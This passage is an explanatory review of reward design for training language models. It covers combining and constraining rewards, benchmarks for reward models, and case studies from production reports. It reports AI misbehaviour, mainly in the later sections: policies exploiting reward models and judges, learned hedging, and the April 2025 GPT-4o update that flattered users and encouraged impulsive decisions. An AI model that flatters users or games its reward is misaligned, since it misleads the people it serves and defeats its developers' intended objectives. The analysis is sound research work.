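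Ye and colleagues use a gate for a different reason: to control caption length. A caption earns the reward for good style only if its length, relative to a reference caption, falls within set limits. A policy can cover more of a picture by rambling and be more accurate by mentioning very little, so the gate needs both a minimum and a maximum. They chose a gate over a penalty proportional to the difference in length because the penalty would have pushed captions towards the reference length from the start, and they wanted the policy to explore first.

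Multiplying two rewards makes the credit for one depend on the other without a sharp cutoff. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning for a second, frozen model, which then produced the answer. Half the reward came from a verifier. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by the change in the frozen model's success rate. Reasoning with a quality score of 0.8 that raises the success rate from 40% to 70% adds 0.12 to the reward (half of 0.8 × 0.3), while reasoning with the same score that leaves the success rate unchanged adds nothing. If the reasoning lowers the success rate, the product is negative, and a higher quality score reduces the reward further. Across three base models, with three runs each, this method raised average coding accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points over training on the verifier alone. The comparison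 introduces the quality score and the change in success rate at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Floors and ceilings instead of weights

Often a developer doesn't want to trade one objective against another at any fixed rate. They want the best answers they can get, subject to a limit such as "at least 90% of responses within 4,000 tokens". Constrained optimisation states this directly:

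$$\max_\pi J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_2(\pi) \ge c$$

where J₁ is the average quality, J₂ the share of short responses, and c the floor. The standard method trains the policy on r₁ + λr₂ and adjusts the weight λ as training proceeds:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - J_2)\big)$$

with a small step size η. While too few responses are short, λ rises. Once the policy exceeds the floor, λ falls, possibly to zero, and then brevity earns nothing more.

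A small example shows how this differs from choosing a good weight once. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write a long answer of quality 1 or a short one of quality 0.6, and β is 0.1. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the odds of a short answer as e to the power (λ - 0.4)/0.1. A λ of 0.62 makes 90% of answers short. If the prompts become harder and the quality of short answers drops to 0.2, the same λ makes 14% of answers short. The adjustable version would raise λ to 1.02, which makes 90% of answers short again. For any one set of prompts, some fixed weight would have produced the same policy, but the adjustable version saves the developer from searching for that weight and searching again when conditions change.

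NVIDIA's sweep over length weights shows how a constraint could help. The developers were in effect searching for λ by hand, and across most of the range the weight had little effect. The unconditional length reward also kept pushing the 7-billion-parameter model toward shorter answers until only 0.2% of its AIME answers were too long, which lowered accuracy. A limit of, say, 10% would have removed that pressure much earlier. This is an inference from the weighted runs, since Liu and colleagues didn't train with a constraint. They do cite Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that collects preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusts the balance between them during training.

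Safety is the most natural candidate for a limit, because developers rarely intend to trade it off against other goals. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents that support caregivers, lists GDPO's treatment of safety as one of five standardised rewards as a weakness. A large enough gain on the other four can then outweigh the low safety reward for an unsafe response.

Constraints can fail when no policy can meet the floor, because λ then keeps growing until the constraint outweighs the main objective. If the floor applies to an average, the policy can also meet it on easy prompts and miss it on hard ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ in any group where only the constrained reward varies, just as it cancels a fixed weight, so a developer has to apply λ after standardising or leave out the division.

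### Mixing tasks with different scorers

Production training often combines maths, code, writing and other tasks in one run, each with its own scorer. GRPO computes advantages within a prompt, so the scorers don't need a common zero, but their advantages all update the same weights. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the 8B reward model's advantages on the apple problem were about 23 times as large as exact match's. A writing prompt scored by that model could therefore affect the weights about 23 times as much as a maths prompt scored by exact match. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) warns of a similar bias in software that chooses which prompts to train on, which may favour some prompts merely because their rewards are on a larger scale.

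Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every group whose rewards vary the same total squared advantage, so the balance between tasks depends on how many of each task's groups vary. A learned scorer almost never gives two responses the same score, but exact match often does. If all 100 writing prompts in a batch vary and only 30 of 100 maths prompts do, writing accounts for 77% of the total squared advantage. Writing's share grows as the policy solves more of the maths, even if the remaining differences in the writing scores are mostly noise.

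Weng and colleagues trained four open models on 13,000 prompts covering instruction following, writing and decision support. Before training, a language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, and another wrote programs to check any explicit limits. The reward averaged the rubric score, an overall judge score and, where a prompt had checkable limits, the share of checks passed. If the parts have equal weight, raising the rubric score by 0.3 adds 0.10 to the reward on a prompt with checks and 0.15 on one without. Weng and colleagues turned off GRPO-style division, so this difference carries through to the update. All four models improved on all five benchmarks, with average gains of 4.7 to 8.7 points per model. The gains are relative to the models before this training, so they don't show whether the tasks helped or hindered one another.

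Bai and colleagues trained LongCat-Flash, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, on four tasks at once. They scored maths and code responses for correctness and length, instruction responses with a rule-based check and a rubric, and writing responses with a rubric, a reward model and length. Their method, RDPO, first maps each reward onto a bell curve in a way that compresses extreme gaps, so that one unusual response can't account for most of a group's advantage. It then removes the correlations between a task's rewards. For two rewards with equal variance and correlation ρ, this amounts to dividing their sum by √(1+ρ), which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and stops a task from gaining influence merely because its two rewards are correlated.

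| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 49.4 | 65.8 | 76.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 70.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 86.1 | 89.5 | 90.4 |
| GuideBench, domain guidelines | 87.8 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| AIME 2024, maths | 86.3 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| HumanEval+, code | 92.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

The gains are largest on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares responses. The training rewards for writing also came from models. On maths and code, where a program can check the answer, neither method clearly improved on the starting model, and RDPO mainly avoided declines seen with GRPO. The large run didn't include GDPO, but a trial on a smaller model did. In that trial, RDPO scored 83.6% on IFEval, against 78.6% for GDPO and 76.5% for GRPO. But creative writing scores fell under all three methods, from 30.1 to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0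 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO.

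## Tests of reward models before training

Before training a policy, developers usually test each candidate reward model by having it score a fixed set of responses whose quality is already known. The standard measure is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Researchers check whether accuracy is useful by correlating it with the quality of the responses that a reward model picks in best-of-n, or with the performance of a policy trained on that reward model.

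### How RewardBench 2 works

The first RewardBench, from 2024, uses pairs of responses, and the best reward models now match its labels on about 94% of them. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, a reward model scores four responses to each prompt and gets credit only if the one correct response scores highest. Guessing is therefore right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on pairs.

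Each domain has its own way of deciding which response is right. For factual questions, two language models must agree on whether a response is accurate. For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, a program checks whether the response follows them. People verified every maths item. In the Focus domain, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased real conversations, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them.

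The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." Sixty percent of a model's score in this domain depends on whether it rates every right answer above every wrong one. The other 40% depends on whether the gap between the lowest-rated right answer and the highest-rated wrong one is larger than the spread of ratings among the right answers.

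Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the first RewardBench. The format alone could explain much of the gap, because a model has to rank the right response above three wrong ones. If it ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it beats all three only 73% of the time. The best model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, where most of the other models scored even lower. These low scores are consistent with the fall in IFEval scores that Bhaskar's team saw after training with a Skywork reward model.

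### Do accurate reward models train better policies?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checks it against trained policies. One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt.

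For the check, the researchers gave nine reward models the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's scores determined the preferred and rejected responses, and one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on each reward model's pairs with DPO. Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the policies. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the model before DPO. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the model before DPO, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with the largest reward model in the experiment, which has 340 billion parameters.

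Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, possibly because a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also picked this correlation out of many combinations of measure and category. The test votes and the final votes came from the same website, and some of the researchers had built the two Athene reward models that ranked highest. DPO trained on a fixed set of responses, so no policy could find new responses during training that its reward model overrated.

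Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that reward models of moderate accuracy, rather than the most accurate ones, produced the best policies. They trained T5 language models of three small sizes to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and the result held at all three sizes. The accuracy of the reward models varied with how long they had been trained, from 49% to 69% for relevance.

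This is weak evidence for a general paradox. Other reward models graded the policies, and the one that graded relevance was right 69.6% of the time, hardly better than the best reward model being tested. If the grades are noisy, the top result is also more likely to come from one of the many reward models of middling accuracy than from the single most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but they did not test this.

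The 2025 benchmark includes a larger check of how well its scores predict results in best-of-n sampling and PPO training. In the best-of-n test, 113 reward models each picked from 16 responses per prompt on seven tasks, and their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. In the PPO test, 17 reward models were each used to train a policy, and the benchmark scores predicted policy quality only roughly. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, as long as they suited the policy being trained.

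In *RewardBench 2*, reward models suited reinforcement learning when they were built on the same model as the policy. Policies did much worse when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Some of the benchmark's highest-scoring reward models had this problem. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top one. Switching to another benchmark wouldn't help much, since *RewardBench 2* scores for the 17 reward models had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores from four other test sets.

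The PPO results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which leaves out any decline after the peak. They are therefore little evidence of which reward models resist overoptimisation.

Best-of-n can also reveal differences between reward models that score almost the same on a static test. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on web pages about maths. They treated the real continuation of a passage as the preferred response and continuations of other passages as rejected ones. Adding a penalty on large scores increased the gain on the 2025 benchmark from 6.4 to 7.7 points, but nearly doubled the gain in best-of-n accuracy, from 2.8 to 5.4 points.

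Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so the penalty must have changed the order of some of them. Fan and colleagues suggest that it removed rare, undeservedly high scores. Removing them would matter more in best-of-n than on the benchmark, because a benchmark item has three wrong responses that a reward model might overrate, while a set of 32 samples can have up to 31.

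### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also uses the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how much this can matter. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, which can be written as

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

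It is low when the reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and it applies however accurate the reward model is.

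Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one. They use constructions such as these two. One reward model ranks every possible response correctly but scores all the likely ones within 0.001 of each other, so training on it hardly changes the policy. Another gives one good response a high score and ranks all the others backwards. It gets almost every comparison wrong, yet training on it quickly makes the good response more likely. Nobody would deploy either model, but they show that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast improvement.

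The proof assumes updates that keep the size of the reward gaps, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not.

In the main experiment, ArmoRM served as the gold reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on its labels, and a sixth reward model used ArmoRM's own scores, compressed without changing their order. Each was then used to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO. The compressed scores were perfectly accurate but raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, but with a proxy the gold reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

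After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in gold reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at -0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, including the one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five ordinary proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects in those models.

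A second experiment, with four public reward models, shows that high variance alone doesn't make a good reward model. One had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise accordingly. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so no single ranking can be right for all of them.

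### Equally good responses

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, object to accuracy for another reason. Benchmarks mostly compare a better response with a worse one, but many of the responses that a policy samples are equally good. Let u be the true quality of a response, in whole-number levels, and ε a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie. They measure two things:

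$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

D is discriminative ability, the chance that the reward model clearly prefers the better of two responses. S is specificity, the chance that it treats equally good responses as equal. With no tolerance, accuracy over all pairs is a weighted sum of the two:

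$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{equal})\,S(0) + P(\text{unequal})\,D(0)$$

A benchmark that leaves out pairs of equally good responses doesn't test whether a reward model gives them equal scores. Suppose that 40% of the pairs in a real group of responses are equally good, and that a reward model ranks 95% of the unequal pairs correctly but never gives two responses the same score. Its accuracy would be 95% on the benchmark but 57% over all the pairs.

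Viswanathan and colleagues use the example request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork's first reward model gives Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of -1.3. It gives Robert Farah, an equally correct answer because he won the men's doubles, -19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win anything that year, gets -18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83.3% and its specificity is 25%.

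Now suppose a policy trained with GRPO samples those three names and Juan Sebastián Cabal, Farah's doubles partner, who scores -15.4. The advantages are:

| Answer | Correct? | Advantage from the reward model | Advantage from exact match against all winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Djokovic | Yes | +1.70 | +0.58 |
| Cabal | Yes | -0.23 | +0.58 |
| Farah | Yes | -0.77 | +0.58 |
| Sock | No | -0.70 | -1.73 |

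Training would teach the policy to name Djokovic, which is harmless here. But it would also make two correct answers less likely, and would lower the probability of one of them more than that of the wrong answer. If the reward model scores equally good answers differently in a consistent pattern, such as by favoring famous names or cautious wording, the policy can learn that pattern. The errors then don't average out as random noise would.

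This changes how we should read reward variance. Variance splits into a part between quality levels and a part within them:

$$\text{Var}[r] = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(r \mid u)\big]$$

The Wimbledon example also includes Barbora Strýcová (-1.7) and Hsieh Su-wei (-8.2), who won the women's doubles, and Martina Hingis (-21.9), who won no title. About 60% of the variance across the seven scores comes from differences among equally good answers. Under the 2025 theorem, all of the variance helps the policy to move. Viswanathan's team argues that only the variance between answers of different quality moves it in a useful direction. The public reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, which fits that view.

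The two results are compatible. A policy needs variance in the reward scores to learn anything, but if the scores vary mostly among responses of equal quality, it learns to favor traits unrelated to quality.

### Grouping scores by uncertainty

If the errors are small enough, rounding the scores can remove the false differences without losing the real ones. Suppose quality levels are one unit apart in score, and the reward model adds a uniformly distributed error of up to half a unit in either direction. It then always ranks a better response above a worse one, but almost never gives equal responses equal scores. For responses one level apart, a tolerance of ε gives

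$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$$

A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3. With two quality levels, a cut-off halfway between them brings both measures to 1. The proof shows that a perfect grouping exists if no error exceeds half a level. Real reward models make larger errors, as in the score for Farah.

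In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so the method estimates how uncertain each score is. It runs the reward model four times on each response with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units, and measures how much the score varies. It models each score as a normal distribution with that spread to calculate the probability that two responses differ by less than a margin Δ. It groups responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group, and replaces each score with its group's rank (0, 1, 2 and so on). Training with this method took about 15% longer.

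For Skywork's models, Δ is 10 and the threshold is 80%. If each Wimbledon score had a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure), there would be a 98% chance that Cabal's and Farah's scores differ by less than 10, but only a 7% chance that Djokovic's and Cabal's do. Djokovic would form one group and the other three names another, giving him an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others -0.58. Farah's advantage would no longer be lower than Sock's, but Cabal's would be lower than before. Grouping can remove a false difference between scores, but it can't make the policy favor the correct answers, Cabal and Farah, when the reward model doesn't score them highest.

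On the Ties questions, grouping traded discriminative ability for specificity in all four reward models. The table shows percentages before and after.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | The benchmark's own Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
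| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For every model, the average of the first two measures rose while the benchmark's own score fell. The benchmark requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one, so a single tie between a right and a wrong answer removes most of the credit for that question. A developer who relied on the benchmark would reject the grouped scores, and would have to train a model with them to find out whether rejecting them was a mistake.

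For a controlled training test, the researchers built a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training pairs favoured the response that followed an instruction correctly. The rest compared two equally correct or equally incorrect responses and favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". The researchers tried mixtures in which these hedging pairs made up 10% and 20% of the total.

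Policies trained on the original scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse, and the decline was much larger with the 20% mixture. When asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, one policy filled its reply with "possibly". Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved most of the gain in following instructions. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% one.

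In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using each of the four reward models with and without grouping, at two strengths of KL penalty. They then tested the trained models on IFEval, GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the difference was within one standard deviation in the other 14.

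One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, but if grouping had no effect, we would expect about as many losses as wins. Each result averages only three runs, though, so a single failure can widen the standard deviation enough that a large drop counts as no difference. One grouped run with Skywork V2 did fail on MATH, where the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The benefit of grouping also seems to come more from avoiding collapses that the original scores caused than from raising peak performance. Skywork V2, the reward model with the smallest gain in specificity, also gained least in training.

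### Ties between the policy's responses

Work on LLM judges from September 2026 seems to point in the opposite direction, towards fewer ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. For each criterion, the judge returned either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. They measured the tie rate, the share of response pairs within a group of eight that have identical rewards. If six responses score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%. They also counted uniform groups, in which all eight rewards are the same.

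Compared with true-or-false verdicts, ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. The policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, they did better in 7 of 8. Yet in all four settings, that judge's ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its verdicts did. Choosing this judge's format by its accuracy would therefore have meant choosing verdicts, which mostly produced worse policies.

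The model that graded the policies, gpt-oss-120b, comes from the same family as the stronger judge, so the two may share preferences. Many of the differences are also small, such as 0.164 versus 0.158 on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

Sometimes accuracy and training results did move together. Asking the judge to assess all the criteria in one call saves money, but it raised the share of uniform groups in all eight settings and lowered accuracy in seven. Policies trained this way did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in 5 of 8. This format didn't consistently reduce ties, so tie rates can't explain its success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that explains first may be misled by its own faulty explanation.

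A low tie rate is good only if the responses that receive different scores differ in quality. In the Wimbledon example, the ideal tie rate is 50%, because three of the six pairs consist of two right answers. The tie rate doesn't distinguish these ties from a tie between a right and a wrong answer, whereas specificity and discriminative ability do. In seven of eight settings, the judge's ratings were more consistent across repeated calls than its true-or-false verdicts. This doesn't show that the ratings reflect quality, because a judge that always prefers longer answers would also be consistent.

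### Which responses the test uses

A reward model's rank against other reward models depends on whose responses are in the test. In the 2025 variance experiment, the five proxies were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The proxy trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on other models' responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's (58.7%). The proxy trained only on the policy's responses was the least accurate on other models' responses (63.0%) and the most accurate on the policy's (66.0%). A public benchmark would have ranked these two in the wrong order for training that policy. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked responses from eight models and found that reward models also tend to favour text from the model they were built on.

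Developers can avoid part of this problem by sampling responses from their own starting policy, having people or a trusted verifier label them, and including pairs of equal quality. This test ranks reward models fairly for best-of-n sampling with that policy, because the responses still come from the same distribution.

Reinforcement learning shifts the policy's responses towards those the scorer overrates. Two of Liu's reasoning judges agreed equally well with the gold judge on a fixed set, but when they were used in training, the gold judge's scores moved in opposite directions. A test on a fixed set can justify rejecting a scorer that does badly on the policy's current responses, but it can't establish that a scorer that does well will stay accurate on the responses the policy learns to write. Developers therefore still need trial runs with an independent grader.

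## Records from production systems

Records from production systems include developers' technical reports, their accounts of failures, and outside evaluations of released models. A released model answers far more requests in a day than any trial run covers, so these records can reveal divergences between the reward and the intended objective that earlier tests missed. They can also confirm that such divergences occurred in large models that people used, which the gold-reward experiments can't do because their policies were small.

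These records are much weaker evidence about causes, because developers usually change several things at once and rarely train a second full-size model that differs only in its scorer. Developers also choose what to publish and have more reason to write about a harmless quirk than about a serious fault, so the published cases can't be used to estimate how often such divergences happen.

### Published reward mixtures

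*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes several stages of reinforcement learning with different scorers. In the reasoning stage, the model trains on maths, science, code and problems that need tools. Each domain and data source has its own judge model or checking program, and all of them return 0 or 1. Solving a maths problem therefore gets the same reward as solving a science problem, and no scorer can dominate by using a larger scale.

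A later stage trains the model to act as a coding and search agent, with more than 10,000 software tasks. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The machines that run the code sometimes crash, which can distort the rewards. If four attempts all solve a task but one machine crashes, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the attempt on the crashed machine gets an advantage of -0.75. Z.ai discards such attempts. If more than half the group remains, it fills the gap with copies of valid attempts. In this example, that makes all four rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. Otherwise, Z.ai drops the whole group.

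For general requests, Z.ai combines rules, reward models and LLM judges. Its report describes rules as precise but narrow, reward models as efficient and consistent but easy to exploit through superficial patterns, and judges as harder to exploit but noisier. The description includes no measurements to support this ranking, and policies in Liu and Yu's experiments learned to exploit both reasoning and non-reasoning judges. Z.ai also adds responses written by human experts, because training only on model-written responses tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

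In the final stage, Z.ai replaces these rewards with a comparison to teacher models. Training on one objective after another had eroded skills from earlier stages, so the teachers are the final checkpoints of those stages. The advantage of each token is the natural log of the ratio between the teacher's probability for it and the current model's. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.1, the advantage is +1.39 when the teacher gives it 0.4 and -0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.05. The released model therefore learns its behavior partly by copying models that trained on different rewards, which makes it harder to trace any one behavior to a scorer.

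The report on the previous generation, *GLM-4.5* (2025), lists a similar mixture of rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. In its training curve for instruction following, the score on an instruction benchmark rose along with the reward. That run left out the other general tasks, so we can't tell from the curve whether the score and the reward also rose together when training included those tasks.

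Some developers use programs to check answers wherever they can. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes checking maths answers with SymPy, an algebra library that can recognise two forms of the same expression, and checking code with test cases. Its training method also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, describes training only on prompts whose answers a program can check. JetBrains wanted to avoid a separate reward model because its noise could dominate the training signal. This is sensible for a narrow set of tasks if the programs are correct.

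Published figures for how developers weight one scorer against another are harder to find. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives them for a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. An LLM judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the ratings are added to give a score between 5 and 25. For some examples, a program also gives a score of either 0 or 25. The developers give the judge's score nine times the weight of the program's.

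If that ratio is a pair of weights, passing the program's check adds 2.5 points to the reward, and each additional point on one of the judge's criteria adds 0.9. A prediction that fails the check but scores one point higher on three criteria therefore gets a higher reward than one that passes. The developers describe the program as an objective anchor that mitigates reward hacking, but with these weights the judge's scores can easily outweigh its check.

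They also give a prediction a score of 0 when the judge fails to return a valid rating, even though the lowest valid score is 5. If GRPO compared four equally good predictions and the rating failed for one, the three that scored 20 would each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth would get -1.73. Z.ai avoids this kind of error in how it handles crashed machines.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on models that act as agents, describes a simpler solution to the problem of units. It scores each attempt with rules, rubrics or both, and converts the results to 0 or 1. This makes the scores comparable in size but discards the degrees of quality a rubric can record, so more attempts receive the same score.

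Most descriptions lack the detail an outsider would need to reproduce the balance between rewards. Z.ai names the three kinds of scorer it blends for general requests but doesn't give their weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubrics in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often document these practices only in part. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, citing reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi, that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length. Even a full list of weights would not be enough, because a reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between responses to the same prompt.

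### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI uses several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published guidelines and whether users like the responses. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Its other changes included using fresher data and changing how the model used memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened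 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

A reward can lose influence in this way even if nobody changes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid reply 0.2 above a flattering one, and the feedback reward scores the flattering one 0.3 above the candid one. The flattering reply is 0.1 ahead when the two rewards are added, but the candid reply would be 0.05 ahead if the feedback reward had half the weight. OpenAI has not published the real weights or the gaps between scores, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

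OpenAI's tests before launch gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used in launch decisions tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's guidelines made avoiding it an explicit part of the intended objective. In A/B tests, where a small share of users try the new version, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users.

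Another weakness of the A/B tests is that they weren't independent of the training reward. OpenAI doesn't point this out, but it follows from the company's description. The tests' metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data as the new reward, so a policy that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on both.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

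The episode is good evidence that user approval diverged from the intended objective in a widely used model, but weaker evidence that the feedback reward was the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the improvement that followed which of them mattered. Retraining the same model without the feedback reward would have been a better test, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one.

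### A verbal habit and its reward

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a more trivial habit to a particular reward. OpenAI's models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. This caused no alarm until the habit grew much stronger in GPT-5.4.

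At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Responses in this style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

A system prompt that asks for playful language could explain some of this concentration, so OpenAI also examined the rewards. It compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

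This comparison rules out differences between prompts but doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward was meant to favour. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring each output again would separate these effects. Bhaskar's experiment with the word "absolutely" is easier to interpret because the researchers added the bonus themselves and knew exactly what earned it.

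The habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins also spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with or without that prompt. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update in one setting can change behaviour in the other. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model writes responses that show the habit, developers reuse some of them for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns from them. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

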